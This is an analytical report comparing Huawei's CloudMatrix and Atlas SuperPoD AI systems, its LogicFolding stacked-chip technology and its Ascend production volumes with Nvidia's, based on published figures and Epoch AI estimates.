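Published estimates of the power CloudMatrix uses per unit of arithmetic range from 2.3 to 2.6 times that of the Nvidia rack. The 2.3 follows from the table, where CloudMatrix uses 1.87 watts per TFLOPS and the Nvidia rack 0.81, counting networking and storage as well as processors. Patel and colleagues give 2.6 in their subtitle but 2.5 in their text, where they put CloudMatrix's total power at 4.1 times the Nvidia rack's, rather than the 3.9 implied by the table. Dividing 4.1 by CloudMatrix's 1.67-fold lead in arithmetic gives 2.5, and a ratio of 2.6 would require about 4.3 times the power. All three estimates therefore appear to compare peak 16-bit arithmetic per watt for the whole system, using slightly different power figures.

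None of these figures measures useful work per watt, which depends on how much of its peak performance each system achieves. Memory bandwidth limits decode, so power per unit of memory bandwidth is a better measure for that task. By that measure, the power penalty is only 1.8 times in Tom's Hardware's table and 1.9 times in SemiAnalysis's text.

### Running DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Most of them work for Huawei and the rest for SiliconFlow, the company that helped Huawei optimize the software. They used 256 of the 384 processors and divided the work among three pools:

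- For prefill, they used 96 processors in six groups of 16, with a complete copy of the model in each group.
- For decode, they used a single group of 160 processors.
- For caching, they pooled the ordinary memory attached to the servers' CPUs and stored the KV caches of earlier prompts there.

In a conventional cluster, the operator tries to send a follow-up question to the server that already holds the conversation's KV cache, because fetching the cache from another server is about ten times slower than reading it locally. On CloudMatrix, every processor can reach the entire cache pool at the same speed, so the scheduler can pick any free processor.

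The decode group has 320 dies, each holding one expert. Of these, 256 hold the experts that DeepSeek-R1 routes tokens among. Another 32 hold copies of a shared expert that every token uses, and the last 32 hold spare copies of other experts to help balance the load.

Spreading the experts this widely reduces memory reads per token. The group serves about 15,000 requests at a time, and each token goes to eight of the 256 experts. A die can therefore read its expert's parameters once and use them for several hundred tokens. But the network has to carry every token to its experts and bring the results back repeatedly as the token passes through the model.

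The table compares the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models. The last row is calculated from the chips' rated memory speeds.

| Per chip | CloudMatrix 384 | H100 with SGLang | H800, DeepSeek's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens/s | 5,655 | 6,288 | – |
| Prefill with ideal load balance, tokens/s | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
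| Decode, tokens/s | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Prefill per TFLOPS of 8-bit peak | 3.76 | 3.18 | – |
| Decode per TFLOPS of 8-bit peak | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Decode per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 607 | 648 | 694 |

Zuo and colleagues measured 5,655 tokens a second in prompt processing. The 6,688 in their abstract is a projection that assumes work is divided perfectly evenly among the experts. Prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and in decode each user received a token about every 49 milliseconds. When the researchers required a token every 15 milliseconds, decode throughput fell to 538 tokens a second per chip.

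For the decode results, Zuo and colleagues also assumed that 70% of drafted tokens would pass a check. The model drafts one extra token at each step and keeps it if it passes. SGLang's figure uses the same assumption, but Nvidia's decode results come from larger batches, 128 requests per chip instead of 96, which tends to raise throughput.

CloudMatrix leads when the results are divided by peak arithmetic, the measure Zuo and colleagues emphasize. That measure suits prefill, but in decode it favors the 910C, which has more memory bandwidth relative to its peak arithmetic than the H100 does. When the decode results are divided by memory bandwidth instead, the H100 leads by about 7%. Huawei's software therefore seems to use its hardware about as well as good software used Nvidia's H100 generation, at least for this one model, which Huawei's engineers had tuned the software to run. The paper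 does not compare CloudMatrix with the GB200 rack.

The researchers split each batch in two, so that one half could compute while the other waited for data from the network. This raised decode throughput by only 6% to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers reported a 35% gain on a cluster of H100s. The smaller gain suggests that CloudMatrix's processors were already spending little time waiting for the network.

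### The Atlas 950 and its network

The next SuperPoD, the Atlas 950, is much larger, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT processors. Xu announced it in September 2025. A full system has 128 cabinets of processors and 32 of network equipment. Huawei rates it at 8 exaFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 and 16 in FP4, with 1,152 terabytes of memory. Its rated FP8 performance is about that of 4,000 H100s, or of 25 racks with 72 Nvidia B300s each.

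A non-blocking network would be extremely expensive at this size. CloudMatrix's central switches have just enough ports for its 48 servers. To connect many more, Huawei would have to add tiers of switches, each able to carry the full traffic of all the processors. At 1 terabyte a second per processor, a tier for 8,192 processors would need about 82,000 optical links of 800 gigabits a second, with a transceiver at both ends of each.

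Huawei chose a hierarchical network instead. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 processors, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Nearby processors have fast connections, while distant ones share links that may become congested. *UB-Mesh* (2025), the paper that introduced the design, reports experiments in which several training jobs ran at most 7% slower than on a more expensive conventional network.

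Each processor can send a terabyte a second into the network, but it may not get that much bandwidth to a particular destination. (Huawei advertises 2 terabytes, which counts both directions.) Suppose the links between pods had a quarter of the full capacity, or 250 gigabytes a second per processor. If every processor sent data evenly to all the others, seven eighths of it would leave the pod, so each processor could send less than 290 gigabytes a second in total.

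The network's true capacity is unknown because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei has published neither the bandwidth between two given chips nor the bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the system.

How much this matters depends on how a job divides its work. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026), a paper by the chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, compares the common methods. If several chips split a single matrix operation, they have to exchange results many times in every layer of the model, so they should sit next to each other. If the model is cut into successive stages, each stage only hands its output to the next. If several copies of the model train on different data, they combine their results just once per training step. Data from the last two methods can cross the whole system without slowing it much.

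Epoch AI expects that an MoE model with widely spread experts would also cope well, because it sends very small messages. It cites a Huawei figure that 96% of them are two bytes long. But the number of messages is a poor measure of the volume of data. In Zuo and colleagues' design, each token takes 7.5 kilobytes to send to each expert and 14 kilobytes to send back. Liao writes that expert traffic comes in bursts and is sensitive to bisection bandwidth, the figure that is missing.

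There are better reasons to expect shorter delays with MoE models. One is that they send a modest amount of data on average. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which comes to about 10 megabytes per token, or roughly 20 gigabytes a second per processor at the decode speed Huawei measured. CloudMatrix's links can carry about 20 times as much, so only bursts of traffic should cause delays.

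The experts also don't have to be spread over the entire system. One copy of DeepSeek-R1 ran on 160 processors, so a pod of 1,024 could hold several copies and keep their traffic inside the pod. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill less than a tenth of a pod's memory. So the weak links between pods may hardly matter for running models. Training the largest models is more demanding, and Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as decode.

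### Failures, floor space and electricity

Large optical networks break down more often than small copper ones. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that would have linked 256 H100s with optical transceivers and two tiers of switches, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

If a transceiver lasts a million hours on average, for example, one of CloudMatrix's 6,912 will fail about every six days. A system with 40,000 would have a failure about once a day. The processors in a training job usually work in lockstep, so one lost link can hold up all of them.

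Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting faults and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. If a failure still interrupts a job, Huawei Cloud has a recovery system designed to keep training going for 40 days and restore operation within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These are Huawei's own claims, and it has not said how often such failures occur. Mint reports that some data-center operators doubt the necessary reliability and software are easy to achieve.

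A full Atlas 950 system also covers 1,000 square meters. With the same floor space per cabinet, 25 racks of Nvidia B300s would take up less than 160 square meters, though these denser racks need more elaborate cooling.

Patel and colleagues argue that the extra electricity is no great obstacle because China is short of advanced silicon, not power. They write that since 2011 the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Nvidia hardware with CloudMatrix's 300 PFLOPS would use about 242 kW, 317 kW less than Huawei's system. Tom's Hardware gives an average Chinese electricity price of about $91 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and $56 in some regions in 2025. At those prices, the extra electricity for a year at full power costs $155,000 to $250,000, or about $400 to $660 per processor, which is small compared with the roughly $20,000 that a 950DT may cost.

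Getting enough power to one site is harder. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors, made up of many SuperPoDs. Liao told reporters that the power supply of a single data-center campus had influenced this size, according to a Huawei press release in Vietnam Investment Review's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026). Xu gave no power figure when he listed the Atlas 950's specifications. CloudMatrix needs about 1.5 kW per processor, including each one's share of the network. If the Atlas 950's processors need as much, the cluster would draw around 370 megawatts.

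Cheap electricity also can't make up for the number of parts these systems need. A CloudMatrix contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic, it uses more than three times as many memory stacks as Nvidia's GB200 rack, and HBM is one of the hardest parts for China to get.

### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

Huawei has put smaller versions of the Atlas 950 into service, but it is unclear whether any customer has a full one. The systems Huawei has described in use have up to 1,024 processors, an eighth of the maximum. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting them out in China on September 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It began offering them to customers abroad on November 30. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive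 to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes the version for an industry conference in October, which had 1,024 processors in 16 cabinets. A liquid-cooled cluster that opened in Shanghai in September also has room for 1,024 processors, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

Huawei's statements in September conflicted. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the company as saying that the Atlas 950 had entered large-scale commercial use. But on the same day Xu told reporters that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Xu's account is more specific and less flattering to Huawei, so it is probably closer to the truth.

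The systems now in service are also too small to test the switches between pods, which are the part of the network most likely to be congested. In the design that Epoch AI describes, 1,024 processors make up exactly one pod, so a system of that size doesn't need those switches.

### The Atlas 960

In 2025 Xu also announced the Atlas 960, with up to 15,488 processors in 220 cabinets, for the last quarter of 2027. At its conference in September 2026 Huawei presented a smaller system with 4,096 processors, which Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026) calls the Atlas 960E. It may supplement the larger system rather than replace it, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* still lists the 15,488-processor version.

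| System | Processors | FP8, exaFLOPS | Memory, TB | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, one pod | 1,024 | 1 | about 147 | In service |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8 | 1,152 | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 | about 1,000 | Announced |
| Atlas 960, full size | 15,488 | 30 | 4,460 | Planned for late 2027 |

Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, and has also moved the 960PR up to the third quarter.

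The 4,096-processor system matches the peak FP8 performance of a full Atlas 950 with half as many processors, so it needs fewer long-distance links. It also uses near-packaged optics, which place the parts that convert signals to light close to the processors rather than in plug-in modules farther away, so electrical signals travel a shorter distance and lose less energy. Huawei says 5,500 of its new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules (as reported by TechNode) or about 48,000 (as reported by Heute). This saves more than 550 kW, or over 130 watts per processor. Huawei also claims that the system will be available 99.8% of the time, which would allow more than 17 hours of downtime a year.

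NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports a claim that the Atlas 960 will train models with 10 trillion parameters 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950 and run them 2.5 times as fast. The 4,096-processor version of the Atlas 960 has no more peak FP8 performance than a full Atlas 950, so for that version the claim makes sense only if Huawei compared equal numbers of processors or expects the Atlas 960 to use a far larger share of its peak performance.

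## LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack logic in layers

Bigger packages and systems give Huawei more silicon, but not more transistors per square millimeter. In May 2026 the company proposed increasing that density without printing smaller features, by dividing circuits between two or more layers of silicon and joining the layers face to face. Huawei (2026) calls the method LogicFolding and the principle behind it the tau scaling law.

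Tau (τ) is the time a signal or computation takes. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, set out the theory in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026). She argues that shrinking transistors was only ever a way to save time, because smaller transistors switch faster and signals travel shorter distances between them. By that reasoning, a company that can't shrink its transistors could still make progress by shortening the distances signals travel.

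### How folding works

Between two ticks of a processor's clock, signals have to pass through a chain of logic gates, and the slowest chain limits the clock speed. At 2.75 GHz, the top speed of Huawei's previous flagship phone chip, ticks are 364 picoseconds apart. Much of that time goes into driving wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, and making it 30% shorter cuts the delay by about half. Designers add small amplifiers called buffers to long wires, but these take up area and use power. LogicFolding puts some of the gates on a second layer, so that a signal can travel a short distance vertically instead of a long distance across the die.

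The layers need far more connections than solder can provide. In hybrid bonding, the factory polishes two wafers flat and presses them together so that copper pads on their surfaces fuse. Huawei spaces the pads 1.5 micrometers apart, which allows about 440,000 per square millimeter, or more than 50 million on a phone chip. Only 5 to 10 million of the pads carry signals, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), and the rest help distribute power. Huawei seems to be ahead in pad spacing. The website gentic.news, summarizing SemiAnalysis, puts TSMC's spacing at 6 micrometers and Intel's at 9.

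He Tingbo's paper reports measurements from the first folded phone chip. The chip has 55% more transistors per square millimeter than its flat predecessor (strictly 53.5%, from 155 million to 238 million). Its fastest core is 41% more energy-efficient and can run 13% faster, at 3.1 GHz. The efficiency and speed gains partly trade off against each other, because a designer can use the time saved by shorter wires either to raise the clock speed or to lower the voltage.

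Huawei has described the 41% in two conflicting ways. The paper gives it as a gain in efficiency, which would mean 29% less power for the same work. At the chip's launch, Huawei gave it as a cut in power, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The larger saving fits better with the drop in voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at equal performance, which TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so this drop alone would save about a third.

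### What "1.4 nm equivalent" means

Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million transistors per square millimeter, which it calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Its way of counting makes the number larger than the usual one. The formula is:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Logic cells sit in rows, and Huawei's density formula assumes two transistors in every gate-wide slice of a row. Real circuits leave some slices empty to separate neighboring cells. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm on SMIC's N+3 process. With these measurements, Huawei's formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimeter, while the standard measure, an average over two common types of circuit, gives 113 million. Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting told Caixin that Huawei's method inflates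 density by 35.7%, which is close to the gap between these two figures.

The table uses the standard measure throughout and counts all the transistors above each square millimeter.

| | Layers of silicon | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 1 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 1 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 1 | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 1 | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | 1 | 224 |
| Huawei's folded phone chip, 2026 | 2 | 175 |
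| Huawei's target for 2030 | not stated | 215 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | not stated | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 2 | 460 |

SMIC has slightly overtaken TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. But SMIC had to form its finest wires by quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four, while N6 needs only double patterning.

The 2031 target would still roughly match a single layer of a 1.4 nm process, since the inflated formula would raise both figures. But they would match only in the number of transistors above a given area. Huawei's transistors would remain in the 5–7 nm class, and Epoch AI expects the folded chip to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a flat 1.4 nm chip. TSMC plans to have a 1.4 nm-class process in production by 2029, and its customers can stack layers too, as AMD's figure shows.

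Huawei's roadmap also depends on density jumping by 37% in 2031, after rising by only about 5% a year until 2030. Two complete layers of N+3 would give a density of about 227 million on the standard measure, well short of the target. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that Huawei could be counting on a third layer, some use of EUV, or much denser DUV printing. Two full layers of their hypothetical N+5 would reach 327 million, which is enough, but SMIC would have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which it has not yet done in production.

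### The Kirin 9050 Pro

The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has shipped. Huawei launched it on September 7, 2026, in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone (TechNode, 2026). The Mate 90 phones followed on October 1. Of the three main models, only the Pro Max, which costs 9,499 yuan (about $1,300), has the folded chip, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

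Geekerwan, a technology video channel, had a laboratory slice the chip open. It found two bonded dies, the upper one apparently from SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one from the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this (Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). The lower die is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits (see also Downing, 2026, in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*).

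LogicFolding is less radical than its name suggests. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei goes further by splitting each major block between the dies. In the fastest core, for example, most of the arithmetic circuits are on the top die, and the caches are directly beneath the circuits that use them. According to He Tingbo's paper, Huawei folded only selected critical paths. The Kirin therefore shows that Huawei's suppliers can bond dies very densely in a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence that they can split arithmetic logic between two hot layers.

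In tests, the chip was efficient but not especially fast. It scored below the best Apple and Qualcomm chips in benchmarks, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max và chip Kirin 9050 Pro*. In the game Genshin Impact, the whole phone used about 4.2 watts, similar to an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Much of this efficiency advantage disappeared in games that Huawei's operating system had to run through a translation layer, so software accounts for some of it. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone chips are about three years behind Apple's, down from four in the previous generation (IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*).

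### Heat, yield, design software and cost

TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* says designs that stack logic have existed for five decades but made little progress because of cost and heat. Intel's stacked processor, Lakefield, also failed because of heat and yield problems, according to Caixin (2026).

Heat from one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.08 watts per square millimeter of the Kirin's footprint. Huawei's Atlas 350 card uses almost 600 watts for an Ascend 950 with about 800 square millimeters of logic. That is roughly nine times as much power per square millimeter, though some of it goes to memory. Folding the same logic onto half the area would double the power per square millimeter.

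Huawei answered this objection in September with a paper, "Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?", arguing that most of a chip's energy goes into moving data rather than computing (ChinaXiv's *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026)). At equal performance, the Kirin's graphics processor used 58% less power than its predecessor's, and its AI processor used 66% less. But Huawei also doubled the number of graphics units, which can then do the same work at a lower speed and voltage, and redesigned the AI processor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of folding. Data centers also run AI chips close to full power, so a designer would probably use any power savings for more computation.

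Yield depends on how the factory bonds the dies. Huawei bonds whole wafers, according to B.W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, quoted by TechSoda. Nobody can sort the dies first, so a good die can end up attached to a bad one. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will. Epoch AI calculates that, at the same defect density, about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. With 400 mm² dies, the size in the Ascend 950, the figure would be about 12%. Switching off faulty cores would raise these yields.

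Bonding tested dies one by one would avoid most of this loss. Yang says Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because export controls are stricter on the tools for bonding single dies. Epoch AI, however, lists both kinds of bonding tool as uncontrolled. It finds tighter restrictions on some equipment for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that pass through a die. Stacks of three or more layers would need more of these vias.

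He Tingbo says that the yield of the bonding process is nearly 100%, thanks to spare connections, and that the Kirin's overall yield is slightly better than its predecessor's. Huawei has not published the overall figure. IT之家 cites an analyst who suspects that packaging yield is still low, since only the most expensive phones have the chip.

Design software is another gap. Ordinary tools lay out one flat die at a time, but full folding requires a program that can place each small cell on either layer and check the timing of every signal that crosses between them. The two wafers also differ slightly, so a path has to work even if its transistors are fast on one layer and slow on the other. Huawei cannot buy the leading American tools, but it has built some of its own, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for folded chips. He Tingbo calls new design tools the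 most important investment of the next decade.

Huawei has published no cost figures, but the die sizes show that the folded chip uses more silicon. The Kirin's two dies measure about 121 mm² each, for a total of 241 mm², compared with roughly 140 mm² for the flat Kirin 9030. Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimeter counts both layers, so each layer averages 119 million, fewer than the 155 million in the flat chip. About 80,000 vias also take up 8% of the lower die. Folding packs transistors closer together without getting more of them out of each SMIC wafer, so the benefit has to come from higher speed, lower power and smaller packages.

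### The 14 nm proposal

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed a different kind of stack in late 2025, with 14 nm logic bonded directly to memory made on an 18 nm process. He claimed it could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips and deliver 120 TFLOPS in total at 2 TFLOPS per watt, which implies a power draw of 60 watts.

The efficiency would be in the same range as the H100's, which is 1.4 TFLOPS per watt with 16-bit numbers and 2.8 with 8-bit ones. But 120 TFLOPS is only about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so a customer would need many such processors. Memory bandwidth is the better argument for Wei's design, because memory on top of the logic can connect to it across the whole surface, which would help with decode.

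Memory capacity could be a problem. Ahmad and Wagner give a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimeter for recent memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. At that density, one layer covering 800 square millimeters of logic would hold about 30 gigabytes, compared with up to 144 gigabytes in the Ascend 950DT. Wei described a design, not a finished product, and has yet to show that it reaches the claimed speed on real AI models, that the memory works reliably so close to hot logic, or that a factory can produce it with a reasonable yield.

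### When folding reaches Huawei's AI chips

Huawei plans to introduce LogicFolding to its AI processors with the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then, it will refine the process on phone chips. Huawei said at a technical meeting in October that it would reduce bond spacing to 1 micrometer in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*. Caixin reports that Huawei has also applied folding to a server processor, the Kunpeng 950, for a projected density gain of 33%.

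Epoch AI argues that this will be too late to catch Nvidia. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic from TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Two such layers would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, nearly four times as many as the single N+4 layer that Epoch AI expects in Huawei's Ascend 970 that year. Nvidia might use an older process for the lower layer, as AMD does, but with N3P the ratio would still be well above three. Huawei's 2030 density target for phone chips is less than half the density expected of Feynman.

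He Tingbo's case for AI chips relies less on density. She writes that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, and that flat designs will run into a geometric limit. Doubling the length of a die's sides quadruples the room for arithmetic but only doubles the total length of the edges, where memory connects today. Moving memory, power delivery and optical links onto the faces of the die would let them grow as fast as the arithmetic.

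Nvidia can also shorten its signal paths by stacking, though, and it can use smaller transistors. Its suppliers have long-term plans to put memory on top of logic. For Huawei, the order of the steps also matters, because folding the logic alone adds computing capacity without adding any chip edge for connecting memory. If the Ascend 990's memory stayed beside the logic at the same speed, the chip could process prompts faster but would not generate answers much faster.

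## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

A full Atlas 950 system contains 8,192 processors, so Huawei's plan to make up for weak chips with large systems depends on how many chips it can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure of 800,000. Huawei expects to ship the same number in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal.

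### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many processors that memory can equip. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds, and its sum matches Epoch AI's own total.

| Processor | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
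| 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their FP8 speed by the H100's, which makes an Ascend 950 worth about half an H100. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds and counts it as about 0.79 of an H100. By these conversions, more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 would come from processors with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

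Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, nearly seven times the average Huawei chip's 0.59. Nvidia's output would total 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's would be just under 4% of that. At the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches 6%.

The result depends heavily on how quickly Nvidia ships Rubin, its newest processor. A B300 equals about 2.3 H100s in FP8, and a Rubin about 8.8 at the speed Tom's Hardware lists. An average of 3.9 H100s per chip implies that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips in 2026 are Rubins. If none were, Huawei's share would be between 6% and 7%. But Epoch AI may slightly overestimate Huawei's total, because it uses the 1 PFLOPS that Huawei announced for the 950PR, while Huawei rates the card now on sale at 804 TFLOPS.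 If all 750,000 ran at that lower speed, the total would fall by about 8%.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

The US announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Samsung used that time to send China 7 million stacks, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

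Epoch AI estimates that about 2.8 million stacks of it remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million in late 2024 and 2025, including those lost in faulty packages. If a fifth of packages fail, the remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 in the table. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

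Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT. CXMT has three factories that make DRAM, the memory used to build HBM stacks. Each can process about 100,000 wafers a month, but CXMT uses only a small part of this capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects the capacity used for HBM to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor, so much of each year's expansion increases chip output only in the following year.

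CXMT may well fall behind this schedule. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that the company plans to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, although only 20% to 30% of its output works. For the South Korean company SK Hynix, the figure is about 70%. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from late November, reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that nobody has confirmed any production at XMC.

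One bad layer can ruin a whole HBM stack, so a small drop in the success rate per layer greatly reduces the number of working stacks. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work, but at 85% per layer, only 27% do. CXMT also loses some very profitable sales of ordinary memory with every wafer it moves to low-yield HBM, since its main business earned a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026.

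Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 therefore looks optimistic, especially as Xu does not expect large-scale supply of systems with this chip before the end of the year. Without them, Huawei's total for the year would be 1.18 million processors, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s, or 3% of Nvidia's output. The forecasts for later years depend much more on CXMT.

Huawei has avoided part of the HBM shortage by giving the 950PR slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR. This does little harm during prefill. CXMT was already making enough LPDDR in early 2026 for hundreds of thousands of processors. Patel and colleagues were not considering a chip that handles only prefill when they dismissed such memory in 2025 as unsuitable for running leading models at scale.

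The 950PR still needs partners with fast memory to generate the answers. Huawei's own test with DeepSeek-R1 used more processors for decode than for prefill. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate has one 950PR for every processor with HBM, so a customer with a similar workload would run out of decode chips first. (The right mix depends on how long the prompts and answers are.)

Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would repeat this approach. But Tom's Hardware reported that the roadmap Huawei presented in September includes a 960PR with a memory speed of 2.4 terabytes a second, a quarter of the 960DT's. This suggests that Huawei expects HBM to remain scarce through 2027.

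### Projections to 2030

For the years after 2026, Epoch AI's main forecast counts only processors with Chinese-made HBM and leaves out smuggling. The table lists these figures separately from those that include other memory. The bandwidth column compares the total memory speed of all the chips each company makes in a year.

| Year and memory | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's arithmetic | Share of Nvidia's memory bandwidth |
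|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | just under 4% | 5–6% (calculated) |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% | 3.2% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% | – |
| 2030, rapid growth of Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | – |

The rows for Chinese HBM alone understate what China can make without foreign memory, because they leave out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

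Epoch AI also splits the gap in computing power into a part due to memory supply and a part due to the chips themselves. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips perform 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which makes a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap only falls by about half, to around 100 times. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

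Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2028 is uncertain. It assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main product that year, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and the more memory Nvidia puts on each chip, the fewer chips it can make. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

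The gap in 2028 is about 32 times when measured by memory bandwidth, instead of 100. Nvidia has raised the arithmetic speed of its chips faster than their memory speed, so a company three or four years behind trails by less on memory. China's shortage is therefore less severe for generating text than for training or reading long prompts.

The smuggling scenario estimates how much Huawei could produce with extra memory. Huawei would need more than $40 billion worth of smuggled HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Even then, its output would be only about a ninth of Nvidia's.

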